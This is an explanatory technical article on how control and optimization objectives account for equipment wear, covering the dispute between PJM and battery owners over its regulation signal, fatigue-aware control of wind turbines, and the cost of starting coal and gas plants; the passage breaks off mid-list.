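The owner of a trading battery decides when it charges and discharges, and pays if the controller wears it out too soon. Other batteries follow a signal from a grid operator. In January 2017 PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid and the electricity market in much of the eastern United States, changed the signal it sent to such batteries. Their owners complained to the federal regulator that the new signal was damaging their equipment.

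### How batteries earned money from regulation

Supply and demand on a grid have to match second by second. Operators correct small mismatches through frequency regulation, paying power plants, batteries and other equipment to raise or lower their output in response to an automatic signal. PJM measures the mismatch with the area control error (ACE), roughly the difference between the power flowing to neighbouring grids and the scheduled amount. A battery helps by discharging when PJM is short of power and charging when it has too much.

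In 2011 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees these markets, ordered grid operators to pay for regulation in two parts, one for capacity kept ready and one for how much a plant or battery changes its output and how accurately it follows the signal. PJM put the order into effect in 2012, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. PJM used a slow signal, RegA, for plants that can hold a change in output as long as needed, and a fast one, RegD, for equipment such as batteries that responds almost immediately but soon runs out of energy.

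PJM designed RegD to be energy neutral, so that charging and discharging balanced out within 15 minutes. A battery that could run at full power for only a short time was therefore unlikely to end up full or empty. Developers built many such batteries. *Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle Aging Mechanisms in Pay for Performance Settings* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2017) reports that over 80 percent of the battery capacity installed in the United States in 2015 was in PJM's territory. *Optimal Regulation Response of Batteries Under Cycle Aging Mechanisms* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2017) reports that batteries provided 41 percent of PJM's regulation by 2016.

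### Why PJM changed the signal

The 15-minute rule caused trouble when a shortage lasted longer than the batteries could discharge. If demand exceeds supply for 20 minutes, the batteries discharge at first, but the signal then has to recharge them to offset the discharge, which adds to demand while the grid is still short. PJM said that this at times caused hundreds of megawatts of RegD equipment to work against its control of ACE. Eric Hsia, a PJM manager, made the same point to Utility Dive, which explained that PJM was in effect paying RegA plants to cancel out the batteries.

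FERC's *Order on Contested Settlement* (2020) describes two changes PJM then made. In December 2015 it lowered the maximum share of regulation that could come from RegD from 62 percent to 40 percent, and to 26.2 percent during certain morning and evening hours. On 9 January 2017 it made the RegA and RegD signals, which it had previously calculated independently, move together to reduce ACE. Controlling ACE now took priority over energy neutrality, and PJM balanced the batteries' charge over 30 minutes only when grid conditions allowed. PJM moved the slow plants further than otherwise necessary so that the batteries could recover their charge without working against the grid.

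The longer window allows deeper cycles. For example, a battery that can run at full power for 30 minutes might spend half an hour at full power, charging half the time and discharging the other half. How often it changes direction affects its wear but not the total energy it charges and discharges. The table uses the depth formula from the trading simulations and also shows mileage, the total up-and-down movement of the signal, in multiples of the battery's full power.

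| Change of direction | Cycle depth | Mileage | Relative wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 90 seconds | 5% | 40 | 1 |
| Every 7.5 minutes | 25% | 8 | 5.2 |
| Once, after 15 minutes | 50% | 4 | 10.7 |

The second row shows the most extreme pattern that balances within 15 minutes, and the third shows the most extreme that balances within 30. By this formula, the third pattern causes twice as much wear as the second. A real signal is less regular, so the actual increase could have been smaller. It could also have been larger whenever PJM suspended the balance altogether.

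The performance payment included a mileage component, which Utility Dive describes as compensation for wear. But mileage is a poor proxy for wear when the signal stays at one level. The battery in the table's last row has a tenth of the mileage of the one in the first row, but wears more than ten times as much.

### What the owners claimed and what they could show

The Energy Storage Association, a trade group, filed a complaint with FERC on 13 April 2017. The developers Renewable Energy Systems Americas (RES) and Invenergy filed another the next day. They argued that PJM needed FERC's approval for the new signal, and that the signal discriminated against batteries and forced them to operate outside their design limits. Utility Dive reported that the association wanted PJM to go back to the old rules.

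Two weeks later, several owners and the association, calling themselves the Indicated Energy Storage Operators (2017), said in comments to a PJM committee that PJM was holding the new signal in one direction almost every day, for up to an hour at a time. PJM used this practice, called pegging, mostly to make batteries absorb surplus power. The group accepted that PJM had a surplus to deal with, but said it should buy a separate service for sustained response, or more regulation, so that no battery had to hold one direction for so long.

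AES, which owned batteries in Ohio and West Virginia, wrote to PJM that July that its batteries were "doing twice the work for half the revenues while shortening their remaining life", and that PJM's changes had cut the projects' margins in 2016 to a quarter of their 2015 level. The January 2017 signal cannot have caused a loss in 2016, though the caps of December 2015 could have. Market prices also fell, from about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2014 to around $15 in 2016, which an analyst quoted by Utility Dive attributed to cheaper natural gas. The revenue figure is therefore weak evidence of the new signal's effect, and it does not measure wear.

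There is even less evidence of physical damage. Invenergy told FERC that its equipment had suffered severe and irreversible damage. RES and Invenergy had supported their complaint with sworn statements, but FERC cites these without giving any measurements from them. No figure for any battery's lost capacity appears in FERC's order, the owners' comments to PJM or the press reports. A convincing figure would require capacity tests from before and after January 2017 and a way to separate the effect of the signal from ordinary ageing.

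PJM's independent market monitor, a company that watches the market for unfair results, said there was no evidence of the damage and that any damage would be irrelevant anyway. It considered the new signal consistent with the batteries' physical limits. The owners' position also had a legal weakness, because FERC has never required regulation signals to be energy neutral and the 15-minute balance did not appear in PJM's tariff, the rates and terms that FERC approves. Developers had relied on that balance when they invested, but PJM had not formally promised to keep it.

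### How the case ended

In March 2018 FERC partly upheld the association's complaint. It found PJM's tariff unreasonable because the tariff left out the rules governing the RegD signal and the method for comparing fast and slow regulation. At about the same time FERC rejected further changes proposed by PJM. Under these, the payment formula would have used an estimate of how much RegA each unit of RegD could replace, instead of mileage. The owners had objected that this would not pay them for their actual movement.

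FERC did not decide whether the new signal had damaged batteries. It told its staff to hold a technical conference on that and other open questions. In May, the two sides jointly asked FERC to appoint a settlement judge and postpone the conference, and FERC agreed. The two sides settled in April 2019, and FERC approved the settlement on 26 March 2020.

The settlement lasted 42 months and left the 30-minute signal in place. PJM agreed to accept regulation offers from the affected batteries at a price of zero, whether or not it needed them, and to pay them the market rate. PJM multiplies that pay by an accuracy score, and each battery could use the higher of its current score and its average from before January 2017. In return, the owners gave up the right to oppose a future single signal for not being energy neutral.

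PJM put the cost at about $8 million, or 0.0046 percent of its total billings over the period. The utility Dominion objected that nobody had shown what customers would get for the money, and the market monitor called the payments a subsidy. FERC replied that the cost was minimal and that the compromise was better than more litigation. The test it applied required only that the package be reasonable as a whole. But FERC repeated its earlier finding that the signal change had affected many batteries' ability to take part in the market, and said PJM had improperly made the change through its manuals.

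The agreement restored some of the income that battery owners had lost through lower scores. It did not pay for wear, so an owner whose battery aged twice as fast received nothing extra.

### Following the signal only part of the way

A battery owner who can't change the signal can still choose not to follow all of it. Xu and colleagues calculate when this pays in a market that charges a known penalty for every megawatt-hour by which a battery departs from its instructions. Under their rule, the battery follows the signal until its charge has swung through a certain depth, and the owner then accepts the penalty instead of letting it go deeper.

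The right depth comes from comparing two costs. Suppose the battery holds E kilowatt-hours and costs R per kilowatt-hour to replace, with Φ(u) the wear formula as before. The penalty is θ for each kilowatt-hour the battery fails to charge and π for each one it fails to discharge. Without losses, a cycle of depth u causes wear worth ERΦ(u) and avoids penalties of E(θ + π)u, so its net cost is

E × [RΦ(u) − (θ + π)u]

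This is lowest at the depth û where the two terms grow equally fast:

R × Φ′(û) = θ + π

Here Φ′ is the slope of the wear curve. With losses, the right-hand side becomes the sum of θ divided by the charging efficiency and π multiplied by the discharging efficiency.

The $3,000, 10-kilowatt-hour battery from the trading examples can serve again, with a penalty of five cents per kilowatt-hour in each direction. One more kilowatt-hour of depth means one more of charging and one more of discharging, which avoids ten cents of penalties. With the same wear formula, it also causes $0.319 × u^1.03 of wear. The two are equal at a depth of 32 percent. If PJM's signal calls for an 80 percent cycle, the owner's choices look like this:

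| Response | Wear | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the whole cycle | $1.00 | $0 | $1.00 |
| Stay idle | $0 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Stop at 32% | $0.16 | $0.48 | $0.64 |

Doubling the penalty raises the threshold to about 64 percent. If the penalty exceeds roughly 16 cents in each direction, the battery should follow the signal as far as its capacity allows.

To apply the rule, the controller only needs to record the highest and lowest charge levels since it started. If the lowest level so far is 40 percent, it stops the charge from rising above 72 percent. Once the charge has reached 72 percent, the controller also stops it from falling below 40 percent. Between those limits, the controller follows every instruction.

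The rule works even though the controller must act before a cycle closes. Rainflow counting always treats the highest and lowest points as the ends of the largest cycle. A move beyond either point deepens that cycle, and a move between them belongs to a smaller one. Once the largest cycle has reached the threshold, deepening it costs more than the penalty, while completing any smaller cycle costs less.

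Xu and colleagues prove that the rule costs at most a fixed amount more than a controller given the whole signal in advance, however long the battery runs. The extra cost is zero if the two penalties are equal after adjusting for losses. Otherwise it comes only from cycles still unfinished at the end, at most three of which can contribute. An unfinished cycle avoids only one of the two penalties, so its best depth is different. In one simulation with unequal penalties, the largest gap over 100 random signals was $3.83. Repeating each signal to double its length roughly doubled the total cost but did not change the largest gap.

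Shi and colleagues then tried the rule on PJM's fast signal, with a 1-megawatt battery that stored 15 minutes of full power. They compared it with a controller that followed the signal as closely as possible, which they describe as normal practice, and with an MPC controller that had a perfect forecast for the next four minutes. At penalties below $50 per megawatt-hour, which they say was typical of PJM, the threshold rule cut costs by more than 30 percent and made the battery last three to four times as long. MPC did worse because its forecast was too short to show that a movement of a few minutes was part of a much deeper cycle.

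These savings may be too high. For the prices in the example above, both papers print a threshold of 11.1 percent, but their formula and stated inputs give 32 percent. The printed value fits a battery that costs about $900 per kilowatt-hour instead of $300. This discrepancy does not affect the proof, but if it also affected the test on PJM's signal, the test would have exaggerated the benefit of avoiding deep cycles.

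The rule also assumes a constant penalty that the owner knows in advance, but real penalties are less simple. Under the 2020 settlement, a battery lost its special terms if its average score over 100 hours fell 7 percent or more below a baseline. An owner whose score had already dropped because of the new signal could presumably ignore a little more of the signal without penalty, but would lose a great deal once the drop reached 7 percent. No single threshold depth is right when the penalty changes this abruptly.

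### Wear on someone else's equipment

The owners of the chillers and trading batteries would have gained from counting wear properly, because they paid for the replacements. PJM's objective was to keep ACE small, and a worn-out battery cost PJM nothing directly. The 15-minute balance was meant to keep batteries from running out of energy, and it had limited wear only as a side effect. PJM relaxed it when it interfered with controlling ACE. That decision was defensible for an organization responsible for a reliable grid, and a better wear model in the owners' controllers would not have changed it.

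In a market, sellers usually deal with an added cost by raising their prices. The market monitor argued along these lines when it said Invenergy had not shown that it could not submit offers that reflected its costs. If the new signal wore batteries out faster, their owners could ask for a higher price, and PJM would either pay it or buy regulation elsewhere.

Including wear in the offer price can cover its average cost but doesn't account for its timing. PJM accepts offers before anyone knows what the signal will do, so the same price has to cover an hour of small movements and an hour in which the signal stays at its limit. The price also doesn't lead the software that calculates the signal to spare a battery during a particular quarter of an hour. If gas plants can provide regulation for less, an owner who has already built a battery may have to accept a price that doesn't cover its wear.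 The owners' proposal for a separate sustained-response service would have dealt with the timing better, because PJM would have had to pay specifically for long dispatch in one direction.

The threshold rule passes some of the cost back to the grid, because when a battery stops at 32 percent, PJM gets less regulation than it ordered and has to find the rest elsewhere. If the penalty equals what that shortfall costs the grid, the owner's decision accounts for both the battery wear and the grid's cost. A lower penalty leads batteries to stop too early, and a higher one keeps them running when the regulation they provide is worth less than the wear it causes.

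### PJM's regulation market in 2026

PJM has since abolished the fast signal. FERC approved a redesign in June 2024, and on 1 October 2025 PJM replaced RegA and RegD with one signal for all equipment. It also began to score performance on precision alone (Olaleye 2025, *Regulation Redesign Phase 1 Production Update*). The second phase split regulation into an upward service, RegUp, and a downward one, RegDown. PJM moved its start from October to December 2026 (Olaleye 2026, *Regulation Redesign Phase 2 Timeline & Testing Update*), and it went live on 1 December (PJM Inside Lines 2026, *Regulation Redesign Enters Final Phase*).

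A battery can now offer either service or both. If it sells 10 megawatts of each, it follows the signal in both directions, much as before. If it sells only RegDown, it charges when the grid has a surplus and does not respond to calls to discharge. Each service has its own price, mileage and performance score. PJM's *Regulation Redesign Phase 2* (2026), a list of questions and answers for participants, does not promise energy neutrality.

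The split gives owners a new way to limit cycle depth. PJM commits equipment for half an hour at a time, so the owner of a nearly full battery can offer only RegUp for the next period and let the signal bring the charge down. But the owner has to fix the amount 35 minutes before the period begins, and so must predict the battery's charge up to 65 minutes ahead. A battery that withdraws during a period scores zero for the rest of it. PJM's recorded score is an average over 200 periods, so one bad period lowers it for some time.

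Since the redesign in October 2025, only equipment that does not also sell energy may include variable operation and maintenance costs in its regulation offers. If PJM counts battery wear among those costs, the owner of a battery that both trades energy and provides regulation can no longer list that wear as a cost of regulation.

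## Wind turbines: energy output against structural fatigue

Unlike PJM, the owner of a wind turbine both chooses the controller's objective and pays for the wear. But many different parts wear, and a movement that reduces wear on one part can increase it on another.

### What a turbine controller sets

A turbine controller mainly adjusts the angle at which the blades meet the air (blade pitch), how hard the generator resists the turning of the shaft (generator torque), and the direction the rotor faces (yaw).

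Grapentin, Sterle and colleagues (2022), in *LQ Optimal Control for Power Tracking Operation of Wind Turbines*, describe how controllers use pitch and torque. In light winds, the controller holds the blades at their most productive angle and adjusts the torque so that the rotor turns at the best speed for capturing energy. In strong winds, it pitches the blades to capture less, which keeps the power at its limit. The power of the wind passing through the rotor is

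½ × ρ × πr² × V³

where ρ is the density of the air, r the radius of the rotor and V the wind speed. The 3.35-megawatt turbine in their simulations has a rotor radius of 65 metres. At 15 metres per second, about 27 megawatts of wind power reaches the rotor, so the controller has to let nearly nine tenths of it pass.

These settings also determine the loads. The wind pushes the rotor backwards, which bends the blades and the tower. Pitching the blades changes both this push and the power, so it can reduce the tower's swaying or add to it. Generator torque twists the drivetrain (the shaft, gearbox and bearings between rotor and generator) and pushes the tower sideways. If the rotor does not face squarely into the wind, the load on each blade rises and falls once per revolution. Wind shear, the increase in wind speed with height, has the same effect. A rotor that turns ten times a minute repeats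 this load cycle about 100 million times in 20 years.

### Damage-equivalent load

Wind engineers usually report fatigue as a damage-equivalent load (DEL), the constant repeated load that would cause the same fatigue as a measured irregular one. They add up the damage with rainflow counting and Miner's rule, then convert the total back into a load:

DEL = [(n₁s₁^k + n₂s₂^k + …) / N]^(1/k)

Here n₁ is the number of cycles of size s₁, and so on. N is an agreed number of cycles, often one per second of the record. As before, k is the exponent of the S-N curve, which is about 4 for steel. Engineers often use about 10 for fibreglass blades.

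Suppose a ten-minute record contains 600 small cycles, 60 cycles of twice that size and 3 cycles of five times that size. The cycles contribute these shares of the damage:

| Cycles | Relative size | Share of damage, k = 4 | Share of damage, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 17% | 0.002% |
| 60 | 2 | 28% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 5 | 55% | 99.8% |

With N = 600, the damage-equivalent load (DEL) is 1.55 times the small load for the steel and 2.94 times for the fibreglass. Three of the 663 cycles do almost all the damage to the fibreglass, so a controller that smoothed out the other 660 would barely reduce that damage.

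Damage changes by a larger percentage than the DEL does. If the DEL rises by 5 percent, damage accumulates 22 percent faster at k = 4 and 63 percent faster at k = 10.

### Economic MPC and proxies for fatigue

Many MPC systems for turbines track reference values for rotor speed and power. Economic MPC instead directly optimizes an operational goal such as output or revenue, as Khalili-Amirabadi, Jalaeian-Farimani and Ghane (2026) explain in their review *Model Predictive Control of Wind Turbines*.

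An economic objective that covers only a few seconds can reduce a turbine's later energy output, apart from any effect on fatigue. At full speed, the rotor of an often-simulated 5-megawatt reference turbine stores about 32 megajoules, equal to six and a half seconds of full output. If the objective counts only the electricity produced in the next eight seconds, the controller can increase that amount by braking the rotor and converting its stored energy into electricity. The rotor then turns too slowly to capture the wind's energy efficiently. In *Lidar-assisted model predictive control of wind turbine fatigue via online rainflow counting*, Loew and Bottasso (2022) avoid this by maximizing the energy that the rotor captures from the wind.

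Loew and Bottasso's objective also includes tower fatigue. Most earlier designs used a proxy for it, typically a penalty on the square of the speed at which the top of the tower sways. Loew and Bottasso object that such a proxy is only related to damage and that its units differ from energy's, so the designer has no obvious way to weigh the two.

The sway penalty can be a very poor measure of damage. If a tower sways twice as far but half as often, its average squared speed stays the same, and so does the penalty. But at k = 4 each cycle does sixteen times the damage, so even with half as many cycles the tower wears eight times as fast.

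Variance, the average squared distance of the load from its mean, has a similar fault. A ten-minute record of 600 one-second cycles of size 1 has the same variance as a ten-minute record with 24 one-second cycles of size 5 and no movement in between, but at k = 4 the second record does 25 times the damage.

Total actuator travel, the total distance the blades pitch, is also an unreliable measure of wear. Khalili-Amirabadi and colleagues warn that it does not determine the fatigue of the pitch mechanism, because the same total can come from a few wide movements or many narrow ones.

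### Counting cycles inside the controller

Barradas Berglind and Wisniewski had reserved rainflow counting for checks after a run. Loew and Bottasso bring it into the control loop by doing the counting just before each optimization. Every tenth of a second, the controller goes through these steps:

1. It simulates up to the next eight seconds with a simplified model of the turbine. This gives a forecast of the stress at the base of the tower. A lidar, a laser instrument that measures the approaching wind, supplies the wind forecast.
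2. It joins the forecast to the residue, a list of past peaks and troughs that have not yet formed complete cycles.
3. It runs the ordinary rainflow algorithm on the combined record, then keeps the resulting pairs of peaks and troughs and their timing fixed, so the optimizer can only raise or lower the future ones.
4. It adds the present stress to the residue and deletes any cycle that lies entirely in the past, because that cycle can no longer affect a future one.
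5. It gives each future peak and trough a target stress. If both ends of a cycle lie in the future, the target is the midpoint between them, and each end carries half the damage. If one end lies in the past, the future end carries all the damage. Its target is the past stress, or the present stress if the cycle passes through that level.
6. It calculates the pitch and torque commands that give the best balance of revenue and fatigue cost, applies them, and starts again.

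Fixing the pairs makes the fatigue cost smooth enough to optimize, as in the battery network that Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues trained.

The residue matters because a tower cycle can last much longer than eight seconds. Suppose the stress fell to 20 megapascals a minute ago, is now 60, and would rise to 70 under the current plan. The plan would extend a swing of 40 to a swing of 50, but a controller that doesn't store the residue would count only a rise of 10. At k = 4, the extension adds almost 370 times as much damage as a separate swing of 10. Storing the residue takes few computing resources, since it stayed well below 100 values in practical tests.

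Loew and Bottasso show the effect of this memory in a simulated gust. When the tower's stress had been steady beforehand, the residue contained only values near that steady level, and the controller did relatively little to limit the tower's bending. They then repeated the gust with a stress of zero in the residue, as if it were left over from before the turbine started. The controller counted a large half cycle and limited the bending more.

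### What the simulations gained

Loew and Bottasso tested the controller on a detailed simulation of the 5-megawatt turbine, with errors in the wind forecast and the controller's model. They ran 12 ten-minute simulations at each of several average wind speeds and weighted the results by how often each speed occurs at a coastal site. They defined profit as revenue minus the cost of tower fatigue.

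The new controller made 30 percent more profit than a conventional one but produced no more energy. Its revenue was slightly lower, so the whole gain came from reduced tower fatigue. Tower fatigue under the conventional controller must therefore have cost at least 23 percent of revenue, which makes the result depend heavily on the price of tower wear. Loew and Bottasso also point out that the conventional controller was not designed to reduce fatigue, and they do not count the advantage over it as a key finding.

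A fairer comparison is with an MPC controller that uses the sway penalty. Over that controller, the gain from rainflow counting was only 2.5 percent, rising to 5.1 percent with a less accurate lidar forecast. With a perfect forecast and an eight-second horizon, the sway penalty did better by 0.4 percent. Despite its theoretical faults, the sway penalty worked nearly as well as rainflow counting once its designers had tuned its weight.

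One reason may be that the new controller also used an approximation. It identified the cycles correctly but calculated the damage from each one with an exponent of 2, although the tower steel has an exponent of 5 at low stresses. Doubling the size of a cycle therefore multiplied its calculated damage by 4 instead of 32. Loew and Bottasso chose 2 because it suits fast optimization methods, and they report that an exponent of 5 did not work satisfactorily with the residue. They also tuned the weight on fatigue by trial and error, as a designer would with a proxy.

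*Adaptive economic wind turbine control* (Anand and Bottasso, 2026) uses an exponent of 4 and expresses revenue and fatigue in euros, without a tuned weight. It also adds a neural network that corrects errors in the controller's simplified model. In simulations at an average wind speed of 11 metres per second, the correction raised profit by 9 percent and substantially reduced the movement of the pitch and torque controls. The extra profit came from higher revenue, and tower fatigue increased slightly. When lidar measurements replaced the simple wind estimate, the correction raised profit by 30 percent but more than doubled the computing time. With half as many optimization steps, profit rose by 22 percent and computing time by 15 percent.

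Their accounting favours energy in two ways. As printed, the objective squares revenue and fatigue cost, so if revenue is €100 and fatigue costs €20, an extra euro of revenue counts about five times as much as an extra euro of fatigue. They also assume an electricity price of €200 per megawatt-hour, about five times the average German intraday price in 2019 that Collath and colleagues used for their batteries.

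Both studies base the cost of fatigue on the tower's purchase price. This method has the same weakness as the usual wear cost for batteries, because the tower's remaining life is worth nothing if the owner dismantles the turbine while the tower is still sound. Loew and Bottasso suggest that some operators may only need to keep total damage below a limit until the end of service. Anand and Bottasso leave out maintenance costs because they lack data and models that link loads to failure rates.

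### Moving wear from one part to another

In Loew and Bottasso's simulations, the controllers that protected the tower pitched the blades much more than the conventional controller did. Pitch travel was about six times as great with the sway penalty, and slightly higher still with rainflow counting. The objective includes a small penalty on pitch speed, but the profit figure excludes the cost of wear to the pitch mechanism. Part of the 30 percent gain may therefore come from shifting wear from the tower to the blade bearings and pitch motors.

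The same trade-off arises when a controller protects the blades. Individual pitch control adjusts each blade separately as it turns, for example to reduce its load at the top of the circle, where the wind is stronger. Hummel, Kober and Mulders (2025), in *Output-constrained individual pitch control methods using the multiblade coordinate transformation*, cite several field tests in which the method reduced loads. But the method usually aims to remove the once-per-revolution load variation completely, which keeps the pitch mechanism moving. They say the resulting wear and the need for a pitch system that can withstand more heat have held back its use in industry.

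Hummel and colleagues let the controller remove only part of the variation. In simulations of a 15-megawatt turbine at 15 metres per second, one setting gave a 50 percent load reduction, measured in damage-equivalent load (DEL), with 16.4 percent of the pitching effort of full control. The 50 percent appears to mean half the reduction that full control achieves, so the first part of the reduction takes much less pitching effort than the rest.

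Pitching the blades less may not reduce bearing wear. In *Effect of load reduction mechanisms on loads and blade bearing movements*, Stammler, Thomas and colleagues (2019) studied the bearings that let the blades pitch on a simulated 7.5-megawatt turbine. Individual pitch control lowered the loads at the blade root but increased the total movement of the bearings. It also reduced the number of very small movements, which do the most harm to the bearing surface.

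When a bearing rocks back and forth slightly, its balls push the grease out of the contact area and don't roll far enough for it to flow back. Metal then touches metal and the surfaces wear. In scaled experiments, this wear appeared within a million cycles. Stammler and colleagues conclude that individual pitch control reduces the risk of such wear, contrary to the usual assumption. They infer this from the pattern of movements, since no sound method existed for calculating how long a bearing would last under small oscillations.

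The two findings are compatible if the pitch motors wear with total travel while the bearing surfaces wear mainly through small movements. In that case, partial control might relieve the motors by replacing wide pitch movements with narrower ones, but bring back the small movements that harm the bearings. The effort measure that Hummel and colleagues use could not reveal this because it does not record the size of each movement.

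A controller can also account for wear in both the blades and the pitch actuators. According to Hummel and colleagues, *Data-driven fatigue-oriented MPC applied to wind turbines Individual Pitch Control* (Collet, Alamir and colleagues, 2021) does this with a formula that approximates fatigue damage in both. The designer still has to choose how much each kind of damage counts.

Averaging the loads on different parts can hide wear shifting from one part to another. Grapentin and colleagues simulated a turbine that follows a changing power demand instead of producing as much as it can. Their controller coordinates pitch and torque and penalizes rapid changes in either. Compared with a standard controller, it followed the demand about equally well and reduced damage-equivalent loads (DELs) by 2.3 percent on average, across five loads and two demand patterns. But the load bending the blade root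 out of the rotor's plane rose slightly when the turbine followed the changing demand.

An average of this kind gives a one percent change in a blade load the same weight as a one percent change in a shaft load, although the blade's higher exponent makes its life more sensitive to load changes. At k = 4, a 2.3 percent lower DEL means about 9 percent less damage, while at k = 10, a 0.9 percent higher DEL means about 9 percent more. The comparison covers these loads at only one average wind speed, so the small differences may not hold in other conditions.

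The thesis *Wind turbine operational optimization considering revenue and fatigue objectives* found that fatigue could fall in every component, without shifting from one to another, and suggests that the whole turbine could last longer while staying profitable. The size of the improvement depended most on wind and market conditions. One plausible way to reduce wear on many parts at once is to produce less when electricity is cheap, because lower power usually means less torque in the drivetrain and less thrust on the rotor.

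Some evidence also comes from real machines. Khalili-Amirabadi and colleagues cite a 2026 controller that helps stabilize the grid's frequency while limiting drivetrain fatigue. Its designers validated it in the field.

### Wake steering

On a wind farm, wear can also move from one turbine to another. Each turbine leaves a wake of slower, more turbulent air, which reduces the output of any turbine downwind. Wake steering turns the upstream turbine slightly away from the wind, so its wake drifts to one side. The upstream turbine loses some output, but the downstream one may gain more.

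Suppose, with invented numbers, that an upstream turbine produces 2,000 kilowatts and a downstream one 1,200 when both face the wind. Turning the upstream turbine by 20 degrees lowers its output to 1,800 kilowatts and raises the other's to 1,500. The total rises by 100 kilowatts, or 3 percent, which is worth €5 an hour at €50 per megawatt-hour.

Turning the upstream turbine away from the wind can raise or lower its loads, depending on the direction of the turn. In a wind of 10 metres per second, a 20-degree turn makes air cross the rotor sideways at about 3.4 metres per second. Blade tips moving at 80 metres per second then meet the air about 4 percent faster at the top of the circle and 4 percent slower at the bottom, or the reverse if the turn is in the other direction. Wind shear already makes the load heavier at the top, so a turn in one direction partly cancels the once-per-revolution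 load and a turn in the other adds to it.

The effect on the downstream turbine depends on how far the wake moves. If the wake clears the rotor, output rises and the loads from turbulence fall. If it still covers half the rotor, each blade passes through both slow and fast air in every revolution, so blade fatigue can increase even as output rises.

A small increase in load can cancel the gain in energy. Anand and Bottasso put the component cost of the tower at €4 million. If the tower wears out in exactly 20 years, its wear costs about €23 an hour. A 5 percent rise in its damage-equivalent load (DEL) would make it wear 22 percent faster. This would add €5 an hour, which equals the entire gain from wake steering in the example. If the DEL fell by 5 percent instead, the saving of about €4 an hour would nearly double the benefit.

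Researchers still often judge wind farm controllers without considering fatigue. *Benchmarking Sequential Feedback Optimization for Wind Farm Power Maximization* (Huang and Grammatico, 2026) compares three methods on a simulated farm of nine turbines, focusing on steady power output and computing efficiency.

Controllers for whole wind farms have taken fatigue into account since at least 2015, when *Model predictive controllers for reduction of mechanical fatigue in wind farms* was published. *Quasi-static closed-loop wind-farm control for combined power and fatigue optimization* (2023) combines a simple wake model with a table of precomputed fatigue values for a 10-megawatt turbine. The controller uses both to find the best settings for every turbine, then corrects the wake model with measurements. The study tests this method in a detailed airflow simulation, not on a real farm, and compares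 its power and accumulated fatigue with those of greedy control, in which each turbine maximizes its own output.

With a table of fatigue values simulated in advance, the controller does not have to count load cycles. This works when the farm's settings change slowly, because designers can then simulate each combination of wind and settings for long enough to measure its fatigue. But the table covers only the conditions they simulated. For wake steering, it would need separate entries for turbines partly in a wake, where extra power and extra blade fatigue can occur together.

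## Coal and gas power plants: the cost of starting and stopping

Much of the fatigue in a coal or gas plant comes from heat, and the worst of it occurs when the plant starts or stops. Grid operators and utilities use optimization software to decide which plants to start, and the software's objective can include the fuel a start uses but leave out the damage it causes.

### How heat cracks thick metal

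A steam plant boils water at high pressure and sends the steam through pipes to a turbine. Containing the pressure requires thick metal walls, which heat unevenly. When hot steam enters a cold pipe, the inner surface warms first and tries to expand, but the cooler metal behind it resists, which compresses the surface. When the plant shuts down, the surface cools first and the hotter metal behind stretches it. Each start and stop therefore puts the metal through one stress cycle.

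A textbook formula gives the size of the effect. If one side of a wall of thickness L heats at a steady rate r, that surface becomes hotter than the average of the wall by

ΔT = rL² / 3a

where a measures how fast heat spreads through the metal, about 0.1 square centimetres per second for steel. Each degree of difference causes a stress of roughly 3 megapascals. A wall 10 centimetres thick that heats by 150°C an hour has a difference of about 14°C and a stress of about 45 megapascals. Heating it twice as fast doubles the stress, and making the wall twice as thick quadruples it.

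Grooves and holes concentrate this stress. According to *Power Plant Cycling Costs* (Kumar, Besuner and colleagues, 2012), metal can deform permanently at each start around the grooves in turbine rotors and the holes in boiler headers, the thick pipes that connect many boiler tubes. Gas turbine blades have a similar problem because hot gas heats them from outside while air cools them from inside.

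Steady running also damages the metal, which slowly stretches under constant stress at high temperature. Engineers call this creep. Creep and fatigue together cause failure sooner than either would alone. Kumar (2020), in *Update of Reliability and Cost Impacts of Flexible Generation on Fossil-fueled Generators*, describes an older plant that used to start three to six times a year and has used up 40 to 80 percent of its design life through creep. If it then has to start 50 times a year, parts may fail within two to six years, or after 100 to 300 starts, though the owner may notice nothing in the first months.

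The damage from a start also depends on how far the metal has cooled. A hot start follows a short stop, when the thick parts are still near their working temperature. A cold start follows a long stop, and a warm start falls in between. A large coal plant cools slowly, so its warm starts come after 12 to 40 hours offline, whereas a large gas turbine's starts count as cold after about three hours.

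### Choosing which plants run

Unit commitment is the optimization that decides which plants will be on in each hour, usually for the next day or week. It looks for the cheapest schedule that meets demand:

total cost = running costs in every hour + a start cost for every start

The schedule must also stay within limits such as the shortest time a plant can stay on or off. Because a plant is either on or off, the software has to search through combinations of these states, as it does for a battery that must charge, discharge or sit idle.

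Suppose a grid operator needs 200 megawatts for four hours in the evening. The operator can restart a small coal plant that has been off since the morning, or start a group of small gas turbines derived from aircraft engines. The fuel costs below are invented, and the wear costs are median estimates from Kumar and colleagues for a warm start.

| | Coal plant | Gas turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel for 800 megawatt-hours | $20,000 | $36,000 |
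| Fuel for the start | $6,000 | $500 |
| Total without wear | $26,000 | $36,500 |
| Wear from the start | $31,400 | $4,800 |
| Total with wear | $57,400 | $41,300 |

If the objective leaves out wear, the software starts the coal plant, which appears to save $10,500. When wear is included, starting the coal plant costs $16,100 more than using the gas turbines.

The choice changes to gas once the objective includes 39 percent of the wear costs. Overestimating those costs does no harm here, but it can when the plant will run for longer. Over 16 hours, the coal plant saves $58,500 before wear, which is enough to justify starting it, but the software would wrongly reject it if the wear costs were set at more than 2.2 times their true value.

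Kumar and colleagues report a study by J. Larson of the utility Northern States Power, who calculated the penalty for using wrong start costs over five weekdays of medium demand. The penalty was small for errors of up to 50 percent in either direction. Beyond that, it was far larger for start costs that were too low than for ones that were too high. Larson's result covers only one utility for one week. Kumar and colleagues believe that most utilities use 10 to 30 percent of the true cost, by which they mean their own firm's estimate. In the example, a start cost in that range would still lead to starting the coal plant.

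### Inferring damage from plant records

Kumar and colleagues worked for Intertek APTECH, an engineering firm that had studied several hundred generating units. They prepared their estimates for the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) and a western grid organization. A repair bill does not separate the damage from starts from the damage that steady running did to the same part, so the firm inferred the cost in several steps:

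1. It took a unit's hourly output over many years and converted every start and change of load into a common measure of damage, the equivalent hot start. A normal hot start counts as about one, a cold start as more, and a change of load as a small fraction. The model includes creep and uses rainflow counting.
2. It collected each year's spending on maintenance and replacement parts and removed items unrelated to how the unit ran, such as buildings.
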